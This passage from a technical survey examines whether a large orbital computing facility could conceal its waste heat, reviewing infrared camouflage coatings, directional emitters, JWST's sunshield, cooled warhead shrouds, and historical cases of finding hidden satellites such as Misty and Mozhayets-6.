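Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Space-to-ground infrared camouflage with radiative heat dissipation*, describe a coating that hides satellites from infrared telescopes on the ground. The coating is designed for four bands of wavelength in which the atmosphere is transparent and satellites are easy to see. It has to absorb light at 1.5 to 1.8 and 2 to 2.4 micrometres, where a satellite shines mainly by reflected sunlight, and emit as little as possible at 3 to 5 and 8 to 13 micrometres, where a satellite glows with its own heat. It sheds its heat mostly between 13 and 25 micrometres, where the air absorbs much of the light before it reaches the ground.

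The coating has six layers totalling 4.25 micrometres in thickness. Light reflects from each boundary between layers, and the thicknesses determine whether these reflections reinforce or cancel each other. In the 3 to 5 and 8 to 13 micrometre bands they reinforce each other, which makes the surface a good mirror and therefore a poor emitter. In the two sunlight bands they cancel, and a layer of germanium-antimony-tellurium alloy and the nickel at the bottom absorb the light. Beyond 13 micrometres, the alloy and the hafnium oxide layers absorb light, so they also emit it well.

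In measurements, the coating absorbed 84% of the sunlight in the first band and 63% in the second. At 300 K, it emitted 13% as much radiation as a blackbody in the third band, 14% as much in the fourth, and 80% as much between 13 and 25 micrometres.

The team then attached a sample to a model satellite outdoors and photographed it against the sky with infrared cameras, which convert brightness into an apparent temperature. The coated area almost disappeared because its apparent temperature nearly matched the sky's. In the 3 to 5 micrometre band, the coated area appeared to be 30.5 °C and the sky behind it 30.6 °C, while bare parts of the model appeared as hot as 42.2 °C. In the 8 to 13 micrometre band, the coated area appeared to be 21.0 °C and the sky 20.6 °C, while bare parts appeared as hot as 45.5 °C.

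A coated object would still be visible against a 3 K sky. In the outdoor test, the background was warm air, and the cameras probably recorded some of that air's glow reflected in the coating. In space, a coated surface at 45 °C would look like a blackbody at about −50 °C in the 8 to 13 micrometre band, against a background near −270 °C. In the team's simulation, a coated satellite's signal is four to six times weaker than an ordinary satellite's in the two thermal bands. If the background noise stays the same, this only cuts the detection range to about half.

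A sensor in space, with no air in the way, could also observe between 13 and 25 micrometres. Even some telescopes on the ground observe near 20 micrometres, where the atmosphere is less transparent. *On the Impact of Satellite Constellations on Astronomical Observations with ESO telescopes* (2020) estimates that a satellite, simplified to a sphere one metre wide, would have a brightness of 50 janskys at that wavelength, whether or not it was sunlit.

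The coating's other limitation is that it sheds little heat. Qin and colleagues calculate that at 300 K it emits 152 watts per square metre in the two bands where the atmosphere absorbs, 5 to 8 and 13 to 25 micrometres. Emission between 8 and 13 micrometres adds about 21, for a total of 173, not counting wavelengths beyond 25 micrometres, which the team did not measure. A blackbody at the same temperature emits 459. The coating emits enough for the satellite in their simulation, a two-metre cube that uses 1 kilowatt and so has to shed only 42 watts per square metre, plus the sunlight it absorbs. But SpaceX's AI1 computing satellite would have to shed about 545 watts per square metre of radiator face.

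The example facility would need 5.8 square kilometres of coated radiator instead of 2.2, and the extra area would offset much of the coating's concealment. It would emit about 60% less light between 8 and 13 micrometres, which would shorten the detection range in that band by a little over a third. Between 13 and 25 micrometres, it would emit about twice as much light as before.

To test the cooling, the team placed a coated sample and a nickel reference on heated plates in a vacuum chamber, below a black surface that liquid nitrogen kept at −196 °C. With 1,200 watts of heating per square metre, the nickel settled at 121.1 °C and the coating at 81.3 °C, 39.8 degrees cooler. The coating can't have radiated all that heat, because even a perfect blackbody at 81.3 °C emits only about 895 watts per square metre. At least a quarter must have left by other routes, perhaps through the supports or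 from the underside of the plate. With the heater off, the sample stayed at −5.7 °C, which suggests it was also absorbing heat from warmer parts of the chamber.

### Surfaces that switch

A radiator could also reduce its heat emission only while someone is observing it. The alloy in the satellite coating has a crystalline solid form and an amorphous one (with its atoms in disorder), and the crystalline form emits much more heat. *Adaptive and ultrabroadband thermal control with solid-state nanophotonic emitters* (Kindem, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports a balloon flight over Minnesota that carried samples of both forms at an altitude of 31 kilometres. In sunlight, their temperatures differed by up to 31.5 °C.

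Each sample stayed in one form throughout the flight, so the experiment didn't test switching. The team has also designed a 71-layer version, so far only on a computer, that should emit 12 times as much heat in one state as in the other. Based on a figure the team quotes for similar materials, switching all the example facility's radiators would take only as much energy as its computers use in half a second.

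In its dark state, such a radiator would still be detectable from 29% of the usual distance, and the computers would have to stop running or store their heat. A switchable surface would therefore suit an owner hiding from a single satellite passing overhead, but it would not help against a telescope that watches for hours.

### A telescope with one cold side

The James Webb Space Telescope has kept one side very cold for years while the other faces the Sun. It observes infrared light, so its own heat would otherwise overwhelm the signal. *JWST Thermal* (Thomson, 2023) is an account of the cooling system by the engineer who led NASA's thermal team. A sunshield of five thin layers, 280 square metres in area, reduces about 150,000 watts of sunlight to about 2 watts at the telescope. Full sunlight on that area would deliver some 380,000 watts, so the 150,000-watt figure probably counts only what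 the shield absorbs. Before launch, ASK Magazine (2013) reported a design figure of 200,000 watts outside and 1 watt inside.

The James Webb Space Telescope's sunshield has shiny layers that spread apart toward their edges. Infrared light between two layers bounces outward until it escapes into space, so each layer passes on only a little of the heat it receives. According to James Webb Tracker's *Sunshield*, the modeled temperatures range from a maximum of 383 K on the outermost layer to a minimum of 36 K on the coldest. NASA puts the usual difference between the two sides at about 299 °C.

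The assembled observatory was too large to test in a vacuum before launch, so the engineers relied on two independent computer models. Both had to include very small heat leaks, since a few milliwatts can matter at such low temperatures. The telescope took 122 days to cool instead of the predicted 120, and 96% of the temperature sensors settled within 5 degrees of the predictions. A year later the temperatures were still very stable.

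This is good evidence that a sunshade could protect a cold radiator. If the shade for the facility's 30 K radiator worked as well as JWST's, only about 2 MW of the 140 GW it intercepted would get through. But JWST's shield radiates the heat it blocks toward the Sun and out of the gaps between its layers, so observers on those sides could detect it.

The cold side also gives off very little heat of its own. Fixed radiators with a total area of 9.2 square metres remove about 0.44 watts from some instruments, and a second set totalling 4.7 square metres removes 0.17 watts from others. The first set removes 48 milliwatts per square metre, close to the rate for the example facility's 30 K radiator.

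If the shield's entire cold face were black and at 50 K, it would emit about 100 watts. The sensor that ToughSF considers realistic could detect this from roughly 900,000 kilometres, compared with 35 million kilometres for the 150,000 watts on the hot side. But the cold side also has a box of electronics that must be within 1.5 metres of the instruments. The box runs at 280 K and gives off 200 watts, twice as much as the whole cold face would.

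### Emitters that favour one direction

If the box had radiated freely, its heat would have reached the telescope, so JWST's engineers insulated the box and put curved, mirrored baffles in front of its radiator. The baffles use the same principle as the Winston cones on DampOctopus's imaginary ship, and send the heat into an arc of about 50 to 60 degrees, away from the telescope.

*Thermal Test Verification of Emission Control through Directional Baffles* (Garrison and Rashford, 2009) describes a test of two such assemblies at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The engineers ran them at close to their flight temperature and measured the heat in different directions with bolometers, sensors that warm up when radiation strikes them. The engineers missed some of their goals because of equipment failures, but the results were good enough for NASA to approve building the flight version.

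In *Directional thermal emission and display using pixelated non-imaging micro-optics*, Fan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) shrank such mirrors into hexagonal cells 70 micrometres across, about the width of a human hair. Each cell has silver-coated parabolic walls above a small black emitter. Because the mirrors steer light by their shape, they work in both polarisations and at all the wavelengths measured, from 5 to 20 micrometres. Seen from directly in front, the surface emitted more than 80% as much as a blackbody. Emission fell to half its maximum at 16 degrees and to about 10% of a blackbody's at 40 degrees.

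Ten percent emission outside the beam provides little concealment, because most of the sky lies there. If the emission stays at that level out to the edge, only a quarter to a third of the heat leaves within 16 degrees of the axis. The facility would also need five to seven times as much of this surface as of an ordinary radiator. With that much surface, an observer outside the beam would receive more than half as much light as from the ordinary radiator, so the detection range would shrink by less than 30%. Larger mirrors with less stray emission should do better, but the emission outside the beam would have to be well below ten percent to conceal the facility effectively.

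The sample the team photographed at different angles was about 2 millimetres square. They also made patterns up to about a centimetre across by mixing cells with different beam widths. One spelled "TAMU", for Texas A&M University, but the letters were legible in infrared images only from about 30 degrees off the axis.

Flat surfaces without mirrors can make narrower beams. The metasurface in *Thermal Holography with Nonlocal Metasurfaces* emits a beam 0.67 degrees wide in one direction and 11 degrees in the other. A second version sends the two circular polarisations of light about 12 degrees to opposite sides. Both effects occur in a band near 4 micrometres that is 1/180 of the wavelength wide, where a blackbody at 300 K emits about 0.01% of its heat.

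Many thin-film emitters also control only one polarisation of light. In *Directional Thermal Emission Across Both Polarizations in Planar Photonic Architectures*, Abraham, Cui and colleagues (2025) directed both, but again only at selected wavelengths. Their emitter uses alternating layers of indium arsenide, some doped with impurities to change how they conduct.

Other experiments test nonreciprocal surfaces, which could offer a way to send heat toward the Sun. Zhang, Kalantari Dehaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Observation of Strong Nonreciprocal Thermal Emission*, made a surface whose emission and absorption differed by as much as 0.43, on a scale where both equal 1 for a blackbody. The surface had to be at 540 K in a magnetic field of 5 tesla, stronger than in most hospital scanners, and the effect appeared in only one polarisation. Nobody could plausibly maintain such a field across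 the Iceland-sized aperture the facility would need.

In *Breakdown of the Kirchhoff's law of thermal radiation* (2025), Efimov, Chang and colleagues varied the properties of a graphene-based surface billions of times per second at room temperature instead of using a magnet. They measured how the surface reflected light and inferred from theory that its emission and absorption must differ, so their evidence is indirect.

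### Warheads in cooled shrouds

Missile designers need concealment for much less time. In *Countermeasures*, Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues (2000) examined whether an attacker could defeat the missile-defence system that the United States was planning. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had brought together the physicists and engineers who did the study. The planned interceptors would find a warhead above the atmosphere by its infrared light and then collide with it. One countermeasure in the study was a metal shroud kept at 77 K by liquid nitrogen.

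They calculated that the shroud would absorb about 670 watts: 540 from the Sun and the Earth, 110 from the warhead through its insulation, and 18 through the supports. Removing this heat would boil off about 200 grams of nitrogen a minute. A 30-minute flight would need 6 kilograms, plus up to 40 kilograms to cool the shroud at the start.

An interceptor's sensor that could detect a room-temperature warhead from 1,000 kilometres would detect the cold shroud from only 1 kilometre at a wavelength of 10 micrometres, and from about 1 metre at 5 micrometres. At a closing speed of 10 kilometres per second, an interceptor that detected the shroud from 1 kilometre would have only a tenth of a second to steer.

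These figures depend heavily on the sensor. A blackbody at 77 K emits most strongly at 38 micrometres, and its total emission is only about 230 times weaker than at 300 K. A sensor equally sensitive to all wavelengths would still detect the shroud from about 66 kilometres. The shroud would also reflect sunlight and the Earth's infrared glow. Sessler and colleagues replied that an attacker could fly in the Earth's shadow, and that a mirror-like surface would reflect the Earth's glow only in certain directions.

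Uzi Rubin, an engineer who had run Israel's missile-defence programme, circulated a critique in July 2000. Rubin checked some of the key calculations and found them correct, but thought the shroud would be hard to build and easy to defeat. Its thin walls would have to survive the launch, and the nitrogen tank would need topping up shortly before launch. Rubin also suggested adding a small radar to the interceptor, which would need a range of only 10 kilometres to leave enough time to steer.

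Dietz, Fetter and colleagues (2000) answered in *Response to Uzi Rubin's "Comments on the UCS Report on Countermeasures"* that a country able to build a long-range missile could solve the engineering problems. They doubted that existing radars would work at such high closing speeds against a target that reflected so little. Neither side had a flight test to settle the dispute. *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that comprehensive histories of such devices are rare, no doubt because governments keep the work secret.

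Rubin's point about radar applies to any cold machine, but a computer has the more basic problem of getting rid of its own heat. A warhead produces only about 15 watts, which would warm it by 0.03 degrees in half an hour. Its designers can therefore trap that heat behind insulation and use the nitrogen mainly to absorb heat from sunlight and the Earth. The example facility would have to remove its heat continuously by boiling 5 tonnes of nitrogen per second, or 9,000 tonnes in the same half-hour.

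### Power, duration and direction

The table compares the main devices with the example facility. The heat figure for the satellite coating assumes that the sample in the chamber was a full quarter of a 10-centimetre wafer.

| Device | Heat | Duration | What it conceals, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite coating, Qin and colleagues | about 2.4 W | laboratory test | thermal glow and reflected sunlight, from the ground in four bands |
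| Emitter with tiny mirrors, Fan and colleagues | about 1 milliwatt | laboratory test | part of its heat, from observers outside the beam |
| JWST's electronics box | 200 W | years | its heat, from observers outside an arc of 50 to 60 degrees |
| JWST's sunshield | 150,000 W of sunlight | years | the hot side, from observers on the cold side |
| Cooled warhead shroud, calculated only | 670 W | 30 minutes | thermal glow, from an interceptor's infrared sensor |
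| Example facility | 1 GW | five years | its waste heat, from sensors in unknown places |

JWST's electronics box is the closest precedent for the facility, because it contains working electronics and has sent their waste heat in a chosen direction for years. The facility would have to do this with five million times as much heat. Directing the heat would also be harder for the facility's owner than for JWST's engineers, who had to protect only one telescope and knew exactly where it was.

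## What observers have found when looking for warm or hidden satellites

Satellites, unlike devices in laboratory tests of concealment, have opponents who are trying to find them. Observers have usually found hidden satellites by reflected sunlight, with help from launch announcements. Heat plays a smaller part in the public record of these searches than one would expect from the no-stealth argument.

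Heat was most useful for identifying nuclear reactors. The Soviet Union used small reactors to power its RORSATs, satellites that tracked ships by radar. The capabilities of military sensors were secret, so Hafemeister's 1989 study of how to verify a ban on such reactors used figures from an Air Force observatory in Hawaii. The observatory, on a 3,000-metre mountain on Maui, tracked satellites with telescopes up to 1.6 metres wide.

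### How the Maui telescope recognised a reactor

A telescope on the ground looks through air that glows in the infrared. To correct for this glow, the Maui telescope wobbled a mirror so that its detector received light from the satellite about half the time and from the sky beside it the other half. Subtracting the sky reading from the satellite reading could reveal a signal a million times weaker than the background.

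In one second, the telescope could measure signals as faint as 10⁻¹³ W/m² between 3 and 4 micrometres and 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ W/m² between 8 and 13 micrometres. In the second band, it was 5,000 times less sensitive than the sensor that ToughSF considers realistic. Signals this faint only equal the noise, so they are too weak to detect reliably. The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of observing time, so raising it to five would take 25 seconds.

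The table gives Hafemeister's one-second ranges for the longer wavelengths. The last two rows apply the same limit to SpaceX's AI1 satellite, counting only the heat from its computers, and to the example facility.

| Source | Heat | Radiator temperature | Range, 8–13 micrometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP-100 reactor, running | 2.4 MW | 800 K | 800,000 km |
| SP-100, 20 hours after shutdown | 27 kW | 270 K | 100,000 km |
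| DIPS, a generator heated by radioactive decay | 19 kW | 330 K | 100,000 km |
| Sphere with 1 m² of surface | 0.3 kW | 270 K | 10,000 km |
| AI1's computers | 120 kW | 320 K | 250,000 km |
| Example facility | 1 GW | 300 K | 23 million km |

Two wavelengths are enough to estimate a radiator's temperature. By Planck's law, which gives a blackbody's brightness at each wavelength, the ratio of its brightness at 4 micrometres to that at 10 is

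R = 97.7 × (e^(1439/T) − 1) / (e^(3597/T) − 1),

where T is in kelvins. The radiator's size and distance affect both brightnesses equally, so they cancel out. The ratio is 0.072 at 300 K and 5.5 at 800 K, a difference of a factor of 77. Real filters let through a range of wavelengths, which weakens the effect, but a reactor's radiator would still be easy to tell from a room-temperature surface.

According to Hafemeister, the Maui observatory routinely detected and identified RORSATs in low orbit. These satellites' reactors shed 50 to 100 kilowatts of heat at around 850 K, far hotter than the rest of a satellite. This is the clearest success for heat detection in the public record, but the observers did not have to search the whole sky because the United States already tracked satellites with radar and cameras.

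The SP-100 was an American reactor design that would have produced 100 kilowatts of electricity and 2.4 megawatts of waste heat. Hafemeister concluded that observers on Maui could have detected it from about 700,000 kilometres away, nearly twice the distance of the Moon. (This is midway between the 800,000 kilometres in the table and the 600,000 for the shorter wavelengths.) The United States never launched an SP-100, so nobody could test the calculation.

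### Why a computer is harder to identify

Twenty hours after shutdown, an SP-100 would still give off 27 kilowatts, about 1% of its original heat, as its radioactive material decayed. Its radiators would be at 270 K, roughly as warm as an ordinary satellite in sunlight. Maui could still detect it beyond geostationary orbit, but its temperature would no longer identify it as a reactor. Hafemeister suggested recognising it by its shape, or sending another satellite to fire neutrons at it and look for nuclear fuel. *Shoebox-sized 'detector satellites' could sniff out a nuclear bomb in space* (Pultarova, 2026) reports a more recent proposal to search for nuclear weapons by inspecting satellites up close.

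Even at full power, a computer with radiators near 300 K would be as hard to identify by temperature as the switched-off reactor. The best comparison in Hafemeister's study is DIPS, whose radiators would be at 330 K, close to AI1's estimated temperature. On a satellite with 20 square metres of other surface at 270 K, DIPS would emit about four times as much as the rest of the satellite between 8 and 13 micrometres. With 100 square metres of other surface, it would emit only three-quarters as much as the rest. An observer would have to know the satellite's size accurately to notice the extra heat. Hafemeister was much less confident about identifying DIPS than about identifying an SP-100.

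Even that comparison would not expose a solar-powered computer, because its total heat depends only on how much sunlight it absorbs. While the computer runs, its panels turn some of that sunlight into electricity, which ends up as heat in the radiators. If the computer stops, that energy warms the panels instead. The total is practically the same either way, so measuring it would not show whether the computer was working. A reactor-powered computer, by contrast, would give off more heat than it absorbed from sunlight.

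A detailed image could show where the heat comes from. At a wavelength of 10 micrometres, Maui's telescope could distinguish features about 4 metres apart on a satellite 500 kilometres away, or 8 metres apart at 1,000 kilometres. AI1 has a wingspan of 70 metres, so a telescope of this size could roughly separate its solar panels from its body and show whether the body cooled when the computers stopped. From another planet, the satellite would appear as a single point.

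### Infrared tracking today

The Maui figures are now almost four decades old. Larger telescopes can detect the same signal much faster, because the time needed to reach a given signal-to-noise ratio falls with the fourth power of the mirror's diameter. *Detection Limits of Thermal-Infrared Observations with Adaptive Optics* (2024) estimates that a 39-metre telescope should need about 1/500 as much time as an 8-metre one. But such telescopes are needed for other work, and many smaller instruments have gone out of use. *Thermal and Optical Characterization of Near-Earth Objects* (2025), which describes an upgraded infrared camera on a NASA telescope, says that astronomers have too few ground-based instruments for observing asteroids at these wavelengths.

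Some infrared satellite tracking relies on reflected sunlight instead of heat. Janes (2025) reports that the British company Spaceflux used a short-wave infrared telescope to track satellites in daylight for the UK's defence laboratory.

The American defence company Anduril is trying to track other satellites from orbit by the heat they emit. Biesecker (2026) reports in *First Anduril Satellite On Orbit is for Space Domain Awareness* that the company launched a demonstration satellite in July and announced its purpose in November. According to TechSpot's *Anduril's first satellite has night vision for catching rivals sneaking around* (2026), the satellite carries a long-wave infrared sensor and flies about 590 kilometres up, where it spends about a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. Anduril wants to follow other satellites while they are also in the shadow, where ordinary cameras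 cannot see them.

Anduril's head of engineering said that the United States currently can't track satellites through these periods. This is probably an exaggeration, since radar works in the dark and the company has tracking data to sell. Anduril has so far published only an infrared picture of the Moon, so outsiders can't judge how well its sensor follows a manoeuvring satellite.

If the sensor works, the Earth's shadow would be a good place to look for computers. A satellite's thin solar panels cool within minutes of entering the shadow, but the radiators of a computer running on batteries stay warm. An owner could avoid this test by choosing an orbit in almost constant sunlight.

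### Satellites that glow at millimetre wavelengths

Astronomers have also detected satellites' thermal emission by accident, with an instrument built to study the early universe. Foster, Chokshi and colleagues (2025) searched four months of data from the South Pole Telescope and report the first detection of artificial satellites' thermal emission at millimeter wavelengths (*Detection of Thermal Emission at Millimeter Wavelengths from Low-Earth Orbit Satellites*).

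The telescope observes at 95, 150 and 220 gigahertz, or wavelengths of about 3.2, 2.0 and 1.4 millimetres. A blackbody at 300 K emits only a tiny part of its energy there, but a nearby satellite can still outshine most astronomical sources. For a satellite with cross-section A at distance d, the expected brightness at 150 gigahertz is

S = 0.2 janskys × (A / 1 m²) × (1,000 km / d)².

A satellite in low orbit crosses the telescope's view within seconds and stays on each detector for only a few milliseconds. Foster and colleagues therefore took the satellites' predicted paths from the public catalogue and shifted the data to follow them, much as astronomers do when they stack images of faint asteroids. They studied a few examples instead of surveying all 2,286 large objects in low orbit that might cross the telescope's fields.

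| Object | Measured at 150 GHz | Expected from a 300 K blackbody |
|---|---|---|
| COBE, a NASA satellite that stopped work in 1993, at 1,440 km | 1.0 jansky | 2.2 janskys |
| Two Indian rocket stages, scaled to 1,000 km | 4.9 janskys | 8.3 janskys |
| Starlink satellites, scaled to 1,000 km | 0.9 janskys on average | 0.7 to 4.5 janskys |
| OneWeb satellites, nearly 1,000 passes | no detection | too faint for one pass |

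The rocket stages provide the best evidence that the observed radiation is thermal. The stages were in the Earth's shadow for 60 of the 140 observations, and they were about as bright there as in sunlight. Their brightness also rose with frequency almost exactly as thermal emission should. Starlink satellites were about 30% brighter than expected at 95 gigahertz, and the team could not fully explain why.

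Some of this heat may come from the Earth and reflect off the satellites. Foster and colleagues treat a satellite's own glow and the Earth's reflected glow as indistinguishable. Their best fit for the rocket stages is a surface that emits 8% as much as a blackbody. Such a surface would itself emit about 0.7 of the 4.9 janskys, so reflected heat from the Earth presumably supplies most of the rest. A machine in low orbit could therefore be visible at these wavelengths even if its surface were very cold.

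The measurements are also of little use for working out what a satellite is doing. The Indian rocket stages are empty, yet they are several times brighter than working Starlink satellites. Comparing brightness at two wavelengths doesn't help either, because at these frequencies the ratio is nearly the same for every object well above 10 K. Brightness depends on the product of area, temperature and emissivity, and Foster and colleagues say that separating them will take infrared measurements or detailed images.

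One working satellite, CloudSat, was easy to recognise because it was transmitting. It studied clouds with a 94-gigahertz radar, and the telescope measured 32 janskys from it in the 95-gigahertz band but only 0.4 at 150 gigahertz. The radar beam pointed down at the Earth, about 50 degrees away from the telescope, so the telescope detected only stray emission. A hidden computer that sent its results by radio would have a similar problem, though a laser link would leak much less.

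The example facility would be detectable from much farther away in infrared than at millimetre wavelengths. If its radiators were black at millimetre wavelengths and faced the telescope, their flux density would be 1 jansky at about 660,000 kilometres. On the same assumptions, AI1's 110 square metres of radiator would have a flux density of about 22 janskys at 1,000 kilometres, more than twenty times that of an average Starlink satellite.

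Finding an unlisted satellite would require a search that doesn't rely on predicted orbits. Foster and colleagues outline a method that looks for bright signals moving in a straight line across the detectors. In their example, it picked out a satellite that they then matched to NASA's ICESat-2 in the catalogue. A track with no match might be a secret satellite, but it could also be a listed one whose catalogue position is wrong, since these positions are often off by several arcminutes. They have not yet run a full search with this method.

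### Misty

The best-known attempt to hide a satellite is an American programme called Misty. Most of it remains secret, so the public account relies on reporting, a patent application and amateur observations. In *The Wizards of Langley*, a history of the CIA's science directorate, Richelson (2002) traces the programme to 1983, when the Reagan administration decided to develop stealth satellites. The aim was to protect American spy satellites from Soviet anti-satellite weapons.

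CIA analysts expected the satellite to escape Soviet tracking because they thought Soviet radars and cameras were poor. But the programme was so secret that its engineers did not consult several agencies experienced in satellite tracking, including the Naval Research Laboratory. Richelson suggests that the laboratory might have been less optimistic.

The space shuttle Atlantis released the satellite on 1 March 1990. A shuttle launch could not be kept secret, but the shuttle's route made the satellite hard to observe. According to Supercluster, an online space magazine, NASA suspended its rule against launching over land so that the shuttle could reach a steeply tilted orbit, and only people north of the Arctic Circle could have watched the release. Within weeks, American and Soviet sources reported that the satellite had failed and would soon burn up in the atmosphere.

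The satellite had not burned up. Four civilian observers found it about 800 kilometres up, in an orbit tilted 65 degrees to the equator. They were Russell Eberst, Daniel Karcher and Pierre Neirinck in Europe and Ted Molczan in Canada. No other American military spacecraft had such an orbit. Amateurs can work out orbits with simple equipment. According to SpaceNews, they note exactly when a satellite passes close to a known star, which gives its direction at that moment. They can then calculate its orbit from several sightings, preferably from different places.

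The four observers followed the satellite through a series of manoeuvres and an apparent explosion. Richelson says the explosion may have been a trick, or the satellite may have been discarding unneeded parts. It disappeared from view around November 1990. In 2000, another observer inferred from the North American air defence command's orbital data that an object about 730 to 740 kilometres up in May 1995 was the satellite.

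The satellite's design is much less certain than its first orbit. Weeks after the launch, somebody, apparently the office in charge of the Strategic Defense Initiative, applied for a patent on a "Satellite Signature Suppression Shield", an inflatable shield against radar, lasers, infrared sensors and telescopes. Edl's *Stealth Satellites, Trust and Deterrence* lists this among several ideas about how such a satellite might work, along with mesh screens that interfere with radar and a hull covered in dark, radar-absorbing material. No public evidence confirms that Misty used any of them.

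Observers knew from the launch that there was a satellite to look for, and in 1990 they found it by its reflected sunlight. Nobody is known to have found it by its heat, though the heat was probably detectable. By Hafemeister's figures, one square metre of exposed surface at 270 K, seen from 800 kilometres away, would have been about 150 times brighter than Maui's one-second detection limit. A cold shield between the satellite and the ground could have reduced this brightness, but only if it reflected very little of the Earth's infrared light back down.

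Edl reports that a second Misty followed in 1999 and that the programme supposedly cost 10 billion dollars in total. *The USA 144/Misty-2 launch patch* (2009), a blog post from the Dutch tracking station SatTrackCam Leiden, describes one object from that launch as a decoy and mentions an analysis of how its brightness varied. That description, too, is an interpretation by outside observers.

### Mozhayets-6

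In a more recent case, Russia openly announced the launch of a small satellite, Mozhayets-6. RussianSpaceWeb's *Sixth GLONASS-K satellite lifts off* (2025) reports that on 13 September 2025 a Soyuz rocket carried it and a larger navigation satellite to an orbit about 19,100 kilometres up. Within 20 minutes of the launch, Russian media reported a military statement describing Mozhayets-6 as an educational research satellite that would test methods of navigating by the stars.

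The United States soon published orbits for the rocket's upper stage and the navigation satellite, but not for Mozhayets-6. The satellite's orbit stayed out of the public catalogue for five weeks. Payload's *Slingshot Spots Uncataloged Russian Sat in MEO* describes how the American company Slingshot Aerospace found it:

1. The day after the launch, a Swiss company had published a picture of the navigation satellite with a fainter, tumbling object behind it.
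2. Slingshot estimated from a database that Mozhayets-6 had a mass of about 100 kilograms, and used this to work out how bright it should look.
3. The company calculated how far the satellite could have moved since the picture.
4. Its network of more than 200 sensors searched that region and found a suitable object within a few hours.

Slingshot knew from the launch record that an object was missing and located it by its reflected sunlight. The five weeks are a poor measure of how well the satellite was hidden, since the search itself took only hours. The public catalogue may also lag behind what the military knows. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the United States had tracked a third object from the launch and initially listed it without an orbit.

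Breaking Defense's *China, Russia experiment with stealthy satellites, Space Force official says* (2025) reports that Ron Lerch, a senior intelligence specialist in the US Space Force, presented Mozhayets-6 as an experiment in low visibility. Lerch put its brightness at about magnitude 16, compared with 6.5 for GPS satellites, which makes it about 6,300 times fainter. But GPS satellites are much larger. A sphere one metre across that reflected a fifth of the sunlight hitting it would be around magnitude 13.5 at the same height as Mozhayets-6, so the satellite is perhaps ten times fainter than its size would suggest. A deliberately dark surface could explain this, but so could the angle telescopes saw it from.

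Dark paint would also do little to hide the satellite's heat, because it makes the satellite absorb more sunlight. A telescope as sensitive as the one on Maui would detect a black sphere one metre across at 270 K, at five times the noise level, after pointing at it for about 20 seconds.

### Smaller radar echoes

China appears to be working on hiding satellites from radar instead. Lerch told the same conference that three Chinese satellites called Shiyan-24 had successively smaller radar echoes, based on data from the tracking company LeoLabs. Lerch took this as a sign that China might be applying decades of stealth research, but the echoes could also differ for other reasons. Ground tests are firmer evidence of China's interest. Breaking Defense reported that Chinese military researchers had published tests of a small satellite shaped to return a weak echo.

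Weakening a radar echo shortens the detection range less than reducing heat by the same proportion. A radar pulse spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back, so the range depends on the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section σ:

d ∝ σ^(1/4).

Edl describes a Chinese coating that its developers say cuts the reflected signal by 80%. That would shorten a radar's range by only a third, whereas an 80% cut in heat would shorten an infrared sensor's range by more than half. Another Chinese design stays folded until needed, with a radar signature 300 times smaller, which would cut a radar's range to about a quarter.

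The coating weighs up to 6 kilograms per square metre, so covering one face of the example facility's radiators would add as much as 13,000 tonnes, more than twice the weight Forethought expects for the radiators. The coating would also have to let the radiators' heat out.

### Satellites missing from the record

All these satellites are in the public record because somebody noticed them. A completely successful stealth satellite would leave no such evidence, so the known cases can't be used to estimate how often hiding works. FAS's *The Stealth Satellite Mystery* notes that governments keep most of this work secret but that it has left public traces. Allen Thomson (2016) collected many of them in *A Stealth Satellite Sourcebook*. The amateurs did not see Misty after its first months, and they knew it existed only because they had spotted it early.

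In 2018, SpaceX launched a secret American payload called Zuma, and reports soon spread that it had failed to separate from the rocket. SpaceX said the rocket had worked correctly, and neither the Pentagon nor the payload's manufacturer would give details. Edl points out that falsely announcing a failure would be one way to hide a satellite, but nothing in the public record shows that this happened with Zuma.

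Satellites can also drop out of the catalogue by accident. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell told Quartz that a lost satellite is hard to identify again if many others have similar orbits. He also described a gap in radar coverage over the equator, where a satellite in geostationary orbit could escape tracking. A telescope could still see such a satellite.

Launch records may become less useful because Russia has decided to stop reporting its military satellites to the UN. Gohd (2026), in *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*, describes the decision as a violation of a 50-year-old agreement. Other countries can still detect the rockets, but they will have less help working out what each one carried.

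An owner who can't hide the launch can still disguise the payload. Edl describes satellites that were mistaken for debris, sometimes for years, until they changed orbit or did something else that debris cannot do. A computer that stayed in its orbit and sent its results by laser would give observers fewer such clues.
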